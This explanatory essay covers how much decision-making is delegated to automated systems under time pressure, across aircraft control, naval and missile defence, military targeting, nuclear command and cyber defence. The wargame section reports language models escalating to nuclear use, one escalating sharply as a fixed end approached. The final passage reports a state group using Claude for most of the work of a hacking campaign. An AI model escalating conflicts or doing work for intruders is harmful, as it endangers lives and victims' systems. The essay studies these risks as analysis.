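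Boeing's MCAS, a control system on the 737 MAX airliner, also had a narrow task. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS was supposed to counter this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added it to make the controls behave as certification rules required, not because pilots were too slow to push the nose down themselves.

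MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down during ordinary flight. Pilots could counter it with a switch, but it could start again after five seconds. Boeing originally limited each movement of the tail to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5. It set no effective limit on the total, so two movements in a row could take the tail most of the way to its stop. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

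Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know about the system they were trying to stop.

The F-16's system acts when doing nothing would almost certainly be fatal and stops as soon as the danger has passed, whereas MCAS could activate repeatedly when doing nothing would have been safe. Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and blocks MCAS if they disagree. It also allows only one activation each time the angle gets too high, and keeps the movement small enough for pilots to overcome by pulling on the control column.

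## Weapons and military command

Some military decisions must be made much faster than others. The crew of a ship under attack may have seconds to respond. Staff who choose targets and plan strikes usually have minutes, hours or days. Leaders who receive warning of a nuclear attack might have about ten minutes. Yet as far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed state still leaves the decision to launch to people.

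### Defending a ship

An anti-ship missile often flies just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar 16 metres above the sea first sees a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The time the crew then has to fire is

$$t=\frac{d-r}{v_m}-\frac{r}{v_i}$$

Here d is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, r is the shortest distance at which the ship can safely hit it, v_m is the missile's speed and v_i is the interceptor's. If r is 5 kilometres and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, the crew has about a minute against a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, and about 17 seconds against one travelling at 900 metres per second.

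A trained crew could probably approve one shot in a minute, but in 17 seconds it would have to notice the missile, decide that it was hostile, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps for several missiles at once. Phalanx, the last line of defence on many ships, is a radar-guided gun that can hit a missile only in the final kilometre or two. The faster missile covers that distance in about two seconds, so in automatic mode the gun finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself.

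Aegis, the system that controls the missiles on American destroyers, gives the crew more choice. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes its modes in *Army of None* (2018). In some modes, a person has to approve each launch. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that matches rules the crew entered beforehand, unless somebody stops it. The rules can cover a target's speed, height, direction and distance. A captain might let Aegis fire at anything that approaches fast and low from the open sea, and require approval for everything else. The crew can also turn a key that prevents all firing.

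Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show why captains find this choice hard. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* while its Phalanx gun was on standby, killing 37 sailors. The following year the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The captain approved the launch himself, but this human check did not prevent the mistake because frightened crew members had misread accurate data. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but they told him it was descending towards the ship.

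### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The opposite kind of mistake happened in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, was wrong and its crews failed to correct it.

On 23 March a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked full communications with the wider network, which might have helped the crew identify the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to respond. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that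 the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he took for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.

A Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, a false ballistic missile track had appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so making the launchers ready started the launch. The officer was supervising the system and could have stopped it, but didn't realise it was going to fire.

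Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and almost certainly hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would still have led it to pick out two friendly aircraft. Two of its eleven intercepts were of friendly aircraft, so a crew looking at a target on the screen had much more reason for doubt than the system's overall accuracy suggested.

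The board also found that crews had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying Patriot, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that drilling them in routine steps makes them worse at noticing the exception. Crews with more expertise, a working transponder, a better network connection and narrower criteria for classifying something as a missile would have helped, and people could have made all these changes before the war. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, and the outcome would probably have been the same whether they approved the shot or watched the machine take it.

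### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons waives the usual senior approval for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks. It also waives approval for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attack is time-critical. So the exemptions depend partly on speed and partly on what the weapon protects.

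None of this requires a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon, and an Aegis captain exercises judgment when he writes the rules for Auto-Special, even if he approves no individual launch. The directive also requires a new review when changes to an approved weapon's software, targets or expected surroundings take it outside what officials originally approved, so at least on paper, a defensive system can't become an offensive one without further review.

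The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that to keep up with AI. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

In April 2026, officers approved a revision of American targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. They did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained it. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. It cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

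A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx does both, so the official presumably wasn't counting older automatic weapons as AI. The doctrine is a forecast, and "may require" is not a commitment. But it shows planners consider speed a good enough reason to remove human approval from offensive targeting as well as from defence.

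Monitoring can substitute for approval only if someone does it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

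### More targets and less time for each

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video automatically. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines images and other intelligence on one map, suggests targets and passes them to the units that might strike them. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and that it doesn't yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time.

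The best public study of Maven's effects is *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She followed the Army's 18th Airborne Corps through a series of exercises. With Maven, a targeting team of about 20 people did work comparable to that of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven doesn't explain the whole difference, because exercises are easier than wars and other technology had also improved since 2003. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to leave alone.

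A corps targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. In the same report, human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms, and less than 30% in snow. On those figures, the officer was spending less time on each target even though the software's lower accuracy gave him more reason to check. The algorithms have probably improved since then.

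The most detailed account of how brief human review can become comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted six Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently, but outsiders cannot check either account.

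| Setting | Decisions | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps officer without Maven | 30 an hour | 2 minutes |
| The same officer with Maven | up to 80 an hour | 45 seconds |
| The corps' goal, shared among 20 people | 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |
| Lavender, in one officer's account | not known | about 20 seconds |

All four rows describe throughput. If the *+972* account is right, many of the men on Lavender's list were at home with their families when the strikes came, and would usually still have been there an hour later. The army could have kept a longer review by assigning more people to it. If a program suggests 100 targets a day and each deserves an hour's work, the review needs 13 analysts on eight-hour shifts, whose pay would be small compared with the cost of the bombs. The reviews became short because commanders wanted many strikes and did not want to assign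 staff to check them, and the enemy's speed had little to do with it.

Some targets leave very little time to strike. A truck that launches rockets may drive away within a few minutes, so a strike approved after half an hour could hit an empty field. Faster software helps against these targets even if it never finds more of them.

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Operators and programs receive the same simulated problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a new threat, and propose plans. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that one program had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, though not all were workable, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. After a later experiment, the Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes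 and produced workable plans 48% of the time, while the best program's plans were workable 97% of the time and came up to 90% sooner. These are the Air Force's own figures, from simulations, and it singled out the best program, but they suggest that the problem of unworkable plans could be fixed.

How much that speeds up a strike depends on the other steps. Suppose planning takes 19 minutes, the commander spends ten minutes considering the plan, and the aircraft needs an hour to reach the target. If software cuts planning to ten seconds, the whole strike takes 70 minutes instead of 89. But if an aircraft is already circling five minutes away, the total falls from 34 minutes to 15, and the commander's ten minutes grow from less than a third of the total to about two thirds. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The commander takes no longer than before, but her deliberation becomes the obvious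 next step to cut once the other steps are fast.

Commanders could also use the time AI saves to check targets. In 2026 the Pentagon began investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran. The US military used Anthropic's AI tools in its Iran operations, but Bloomberg did not report that AI had chosen the school. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This check takes a computer seconds, and the person needs extra time only for flagged targets.

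### Drones that lose their operators

In Ukraine, where armies have the most experience with drones, the pressure for autonomy comes largely from jamming, cost and a shortage of people.

Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot. Jamming, hills and distance can break the link, and the drone then usually crashes or drifts off course. One remedy is to let the pilot choose a target on the screen and have the drone steer itself over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The pilot still chooses the target, so this is bounded automation, much like a fire-and-forget missile. The drone hits more often because it doesn't need the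 radio link over the last stretch, and its reactions may be no faster than the pilot's.

Jamming could justify wider delegation than speed does. A drone that loses contact before anyone has chosen a target must either give up or choose one itself, and the link may stay broken for the whole flight. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. It says nobody has fielded drones with true end-to-end autonomy, but later in the same analysis it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The second claim probably refers to drones that can find and attack certain targets by themselves but can't manage a whole mission.

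Saving labour is another reason to automate. A strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that wanted 1,000 such drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. It would need far fewer if each commander supervised ten drones that flew themselves, but each commander would then have less attention for each drone, just as Maven's users have less time for each target.

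Defenders face a similar problem. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, or roughly 170 a day, along with 222 missiles. A Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres per hour and may take two hours to reach its target, so defenders have plenty of time to decide whether to shoot it down. But a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, a Shahed costs perhaps a hundredth of that, and there are never enough gun crews. Automatic guns and cheap interceptor drones would help mainly by letting defenders stop more drones in a night.

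The American plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command follows the same logic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified it by saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He was talking about how quickly armies adopt new weapons, a matter of turnaround, and went on to mention cheap computing and low-cost precision weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement doesn't mention reacting faster than an enemy. The Pentagon wants the command to be operating by October 2027.

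Protecting crews is another reason to use drones. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, 155 aircraft took part in the operation to rescue its two crew members, and nobody would have mounted such an operation for a drone.

### Does the faster commander win?

The usual argument for speed in command comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle faster changes the situation before his opponent has finished reacting to the last change, so the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd and his followers applied the idea to whole armies.

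Scharre reasons that if each side can gain by shortening its decision cycle, machines will make more of the decisions, until the fighting moves too fast for people to follow. Some Chinese military writers call that point a "battlefield singularity". Scharre doesn't recommend it. He fears that two automated forces could set each other off, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010, and that no outside authority could halt a war as the Chicago exchange halted futures trading.

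Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reply in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes only one part of a decision easier, which is prediction. They define prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. A decision also needs good data and judgment about what to want, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk of hitting the hospital beside it. When prediction becomes easier, data and judgment become more valuable, and enemies have more reason to corrupt the data. On this view, missile defence suits automation because radar data are usually good and everyone on the ship agrees about the goal, but few decisions in a campaign meet those conditions.

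*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), by Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, goes further. It argues that machine learning generalises from past examples, whereas a commander has to guess the best explanation for a few ambiguous clues in a situation that may have no precedent. Wars also don't offer thousands of repetitions to learn from, as chess does. Their claim about what machines cannot do has held up least well, since language models have become much better at open-ended reasoning since 2023, but their doubts about fast command don't depend on it. An army still has to move fuel, shells and soldiers. If a general makes a decision in a second instead of two hours, but then waits two days for a brigade to arrive, she has shortened the manoeuvre by only 4%.

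The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both sides of the debate over speed. Gunners there gain a great deal from hitting an enemy gun before it moves, which is a small-scale example of Boyd's cycle. But both armies have sped up their targeting with drones and software, and the front has moved slowly for most of the war since late 2022. Such speed seems to win exchanges of fire more often than campaigns, partly because the enemy copies it. Boyd's scheme also supports automation less than people sometimes claim. He thought orientation mattered most, and a commander who misunderstands the situation only makes more mistakes by going through the cycle faster.

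### Nuclear launch

A nuclear missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 to 15. Once officers had detected and confirmed the launch and reached the president, he might have less than ten minutes to respond before the warheads landed. People have faced this deadline for decades without handing the decision to machines, which suggests that short deadlines alone are not enough to make them do so.

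One reason it hasn't is that a late decision keeps most of its value. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles, which a large attack might destroy in their silos. It also has submarines that an enemy can't find, and they could retaliate the next day. A fast launch would save some of the land-based missiles, but the threat of retaliation doesn't depend on it. On the time-utility curves described earlier, the decision's value drops at impact but remains high afterward.

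The other reason is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a real surprise attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, while the warning system produces a serious false alarm once a decade. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.1}\approx 1\%$$

Suppose a second, independent set of sensors, which gives a false alarm only once in 1,000 tries, also reports an attack. The probability of a real attack rises to about 91%. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 99 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles, Horvitz's threshold for acting is 99%, so even two agreeing warnings are not enough. The inputs are guesses, and the ratio of 99 is surely too low.

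Missile warning systems have produced serious false alarms. In 1979 someone loaded a training scenario into the computers of the American warning centre, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. A faulty chip caused another false alarm in 1980. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had never been in that situation before. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, and a program set to launch whenever they reported missiles would have launched in response.

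The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In the version they built, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would decide. The automation relieved leaders of the need to hurry, because they could wait out an uncertain warning knowing that retaliation could follow even if they died.

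Some Americans want something similar. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to respond, and that the country might need an AI system with responses chosen in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the same year that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. An alternative is to make the weapons and the chain of command harder to destroy, so that nobody has to respond within minutes.

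Several governments have since committed to keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar statements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a related principle into law the following month. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. Outsiders cannot verify any of these promises, and a later American president can rewrite the policy review.

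The most important word in the American version is "informing". A president with six minutes cannot check what his staff tell him. If software had assessed the attack, ranked the options and estimated the casualties, he would still make the decision, but he would have little basis for disagreeing with the software. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the final choice.

### Wargames with machines in command

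*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players representing the United States, its allies and China commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and decided how much to leave to them. Some of the systems reacted to events faster than players could signal restraint, which led to escalation that nobody had intended. The researchers also noticed that uncrewed forces were harder to use as a signal, because an enemy may see little resolve in the use of a drone and little aggression in destroying one. This was a single game, built partly to explore this danger, so it shows how such a failure could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

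For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries in wargames covering two simulated weeks. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps that the researchers couldn't predict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how deadlines affect AI models' decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, and lost them all. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply as that turn approached, and won about three quarters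 of the time.

The deadline in Payne's games was part of the fictional scenario. GPT-5.2 had as long to reason about its last move as about its first, so haste can't explain the change. It escalated because losing was about to become permanent. A human leader might do the same, but the games had no human players for comparison, and newer models may behave differently. If the result holds up, slowing a crisis down would help even where machines make the decisions, because the prospect of another chance gives a leader or a program less reason to gamble.

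## Cyber attack and defence

Companies, hospitals and city councils also have opponents, some of whom act within minutes. An intruder might get into a computer network with a stolen password, through a software flaw, or by phoning the help desk and pretending to be an employee. The intruder moves from the first computer to others, then copies valuable data or encrypts it and demands money. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any stage, but the time they have ranges from seconds to months.

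### How fast intruders move

When a software maker announces a security flaw, it usually publishes a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. Attackers also learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they start scanning for computers that have it within 15 minutes, according to Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Unit 42 investigates intrusions for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and the report draws on more than 750 cases from 2025.

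Some attackers exploit a flaw before a patch for it exists, and even instant patching would not stop those attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that exploitation begins on average seven days before a patch comes out. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could heavily skew that average, so it doesn't mean that most flaws are exploited before they are patched.

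Criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to CrowdStrike (2026). CrowdStrike took these measurements itself, and it sells software to stop such attacks.

In the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases, intruders stole data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. But the share who stole data within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. Few thefts take between one and five hours, so a small shift in the mix of cases lowered the cutoff for the fastest quarter by more than three hours. The median theft took two days.

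Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so there is almost nothing left to hand over, though the second group doesn't necessarily start work straight away. The arrangement appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In those cases defenders have less time to respond, because an infection that looks minor may already have given a ransomware gang everything it needs.

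### How long defenders take

Patching is much slower than any of this. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telephone company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% the year before.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes some of the data behind the study and gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw known to have been exploited to fixing it. The nine days probably refer to fixing the flaw on a single computer, and the 43 days to fixing it everywhere it occurs. After 28 days, 35% of the instances were still unfixed.

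Installing a patch usually takes minutes. Most of the delay comes from finding the affected computers, testing the patch, getting approval and waiting for a night when the system can be offline. The workload has also grown, with Abbasi counting 527 million instances of known-exploited flaws, up from 69 million four years earlier, while the nine-day median held steady. Verizon suggests these figures may be close to the best that any process based on human review and approval can achieve.

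Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair, which his employer Qualys sells, will close the gap. His data suggest that predicting which flaws attackers will use and fixing those first would also partly close it. Organisations patched 64 million instances before the US government added the flaws to its list of those under attack. That was only 12% of the total, so there seems to be plenty of room to set better priorities without removing human approval.

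Defenders are also slow to notice intruders. In Kutscher's data, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. In 48% of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else. If a company takes 14 days to notice an intruder and an hour to approve a response, making the approval instant saves 0.3% of the total time.

But investigators like Mandiant mostly see serious intrusions that got past the automatic defences. When a program cuts off an infected laptop after 30 seconds, the company has no need to hire them. The 14-day figure therefore makes detection look slower than it is across all attacks, and makes automatic response look less useful than it is.

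| Stage | Intruders | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw becomes public | scanning within 15 minutes | 43 days to patch it fully (median) |
| Spread from the first computer | 29 minutes on average | seconds or minutes to isolate it automatically, often much longer if someone checks first |
| Data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of cases, two days at the median | 14 days to discover the intrusion (median) |

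The figures come from different companies with different customers, so small differences between them mean little.

### What software may do without asking

Some attacks leave no time for a person to respond. In a denial-of-service attack, thousands of computers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which sells protection against these attacks, blocked one that lasted 45 seconds. Filtering software has to deal with an attack that short by itself.

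When an intruder needs 29 minutes to spread, an analyst has time to approve the response if alerts are checked promptly. For example, if software raises an alert after five minutes, the alert waits in a queue for 20, and an analyst spends ten checking it (all three figures are invented), the response comes after 35 minutes, which is too late. Without the queue, it would come after 15 minutes, even with the analyst's check. More analysts would solve this problem, as long as some of them worked nights. Software runs at all hours, and as with the implanted defibrillator, that may be worth more than its quick reactions. The security company Sophos reported in 2025 that attackers launched 83% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. They may not have chosen these hours deliberately, since an office that is open 50 hours a week is closed 70% of the time.

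Many defensive actions are already automatic. Email filters remove suspicious messages, firewalls block traffic, antivirus programs quarantine files, and security software can isolate a computer from the network or suspend an account. Changing the software that runs a business, or shutting down a service that customers use, usually needs a person's approval.

The cost of a false alarm explains most of the difference. If a program isolates an employee's laptop by mistake, the company might lose an hour of work worth $100. If the alarm is real, isolating the laptop in time might save $50,000. In Horvitz's formula for when a program should act, the threshold is

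$$p^*=\frac{100}{50{,}000+100}\approx 0.2\%$$

so isolating the laptop makes sense even if only one alarm in 500 is real. Shutting down an online shop by mistake might cost $450,000. If doing so in time would also save $50,000, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests how much to automate each kind of act. He considers reversibility the most important test, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. His form of bounded automation is an "action envelope", which an accountable person sets in advance. If an act falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, the software may not take it.

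| Defensive act | Harm if it is a mistake | Ghanem's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts by importance | an analyst looks at the wrong one first | fully automatic |
| Block a source of traffic | some visitors cannot connect until the block expires | automatic within set limits |
| Isolate a server in use | a service may stop | automatic if staff have tested how to restore it, otherwise approval |
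| Install an AI-written patch on live systems | the software may fail | automatic after tests and a trial on a few machines, with automatic rollback; otherwise approval |
| Turn off a security control | an intruder may get in | people always decide |

These limits are Ghanem's judgement, and he reports no experiment that tests them. But they fit common practice fairly well, and they explain why two equally urgent acts can be treated differently.

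Attackers can also use automatic defences against their owners. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out. If a hospital had a rule that automatically shut down its network, an extortionist could trigger it with very little effort. Ghanem therefore wants more caution where an adversary can influence the software's input.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

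On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a small file to its customers' Windows computers to help its security software recognise a newly observed attack technique. The file made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the mistake because they had a bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, or more than 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file didn't fix most of them, because they crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians often had to visit each computer and delete the file by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

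The accident happened without any intruder. CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to all its customers at once so that protection would reach them quickly. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software to avoid this sort of accident, but that setting applied to the program and not the data files, so they had delegated more to CrowdStrike than they probably realised.

If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have received the new protection an hour later. That delay could matter against a program that spreads by itself. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. But Microsoft had published the patch for the flaw six months earlier, so releasing it an hour later would have made no difference.

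CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Both changes slow updates a little, but neither requires a person to approve every response to an attack. The outage is a good reason to test a change before making it on millions of computers at once, but it gives little reason to stop software from isolating a single laptop.

### How many organisations allow it

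Survey results differ on how many organisations let software respond without approval. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of respondents said AI could take some corrective actions by itself in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports on a survey by the company Kai of 500 heads of security, 32% of whom allowed automatic fixes without approval. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* cites a survey by the training organisation SANS that put the figure for automated incident response at 39%.

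Part of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. A company whose antivirus program has deleted infected files for 20 years might not describe that as AI acting independently. "Automated response" can also include a program that prepares an action and waits for someone to click. In an earlier survey by SANS (2024), 64% of organisations were building in some automatic response, but only 16% had fully automated it. The security company OPSWAT gives a figure of 13% for full automation from another SANS survey, in which 90% of organisations used automatic detection.

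In a Darktrace survey of 1,500 professionals, 18% of the heads of security said their AI could act independently. The figure was 9% among the analysts who handle threats, and they are probably in a better position to know.

In Kai's survey, as Campus Technology reports it, 52% of heads of security cited a lack of trust in automated decisions as an obstacle and 43% cited governance and compliance, but only 21% cited budgets. They have some reason for distrust. In the 2026 SANS survey of 536 professionals, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). The main complaints were false alarms, missed threats and confident answers that turned out to be wrong.

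Accuracy is only part of the explanation. In a survey by the security company Arctic Wolf, 72% of respondents thought AI was better than people at identifying threats. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* says that worries about privacy, accountability and a lack of human intuition were nevertheless slowing its use. A security manager can explain why she approved a bad shutdown, but if a program did it, she may have to answer for a decision she didn't make and can't explain.

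Darktrace, Kai and Arctic Wolf all sell security products, so they have an interest in presenting human approval as an obstacle. Even so, their surveys don't show most organisations giving it up. In Kai's survey, 63% of heads of security thought attackers had the advantage, but only about half as many allowed automatic fixes.

### What AI has changed

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the company's summary of its investigators' findings, credits AI with making attacks faster, but acknowledges that much of the attackers' use of AI happens on their own computers, where investigators can't see it. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and says most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and system failures. The speeds measured in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on attacks, and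 intrusions in 2026 may look different.

Anthropic published the best-known case in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, making requests faster than any human team could. People still made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because some of the passwords it produced didn't work.

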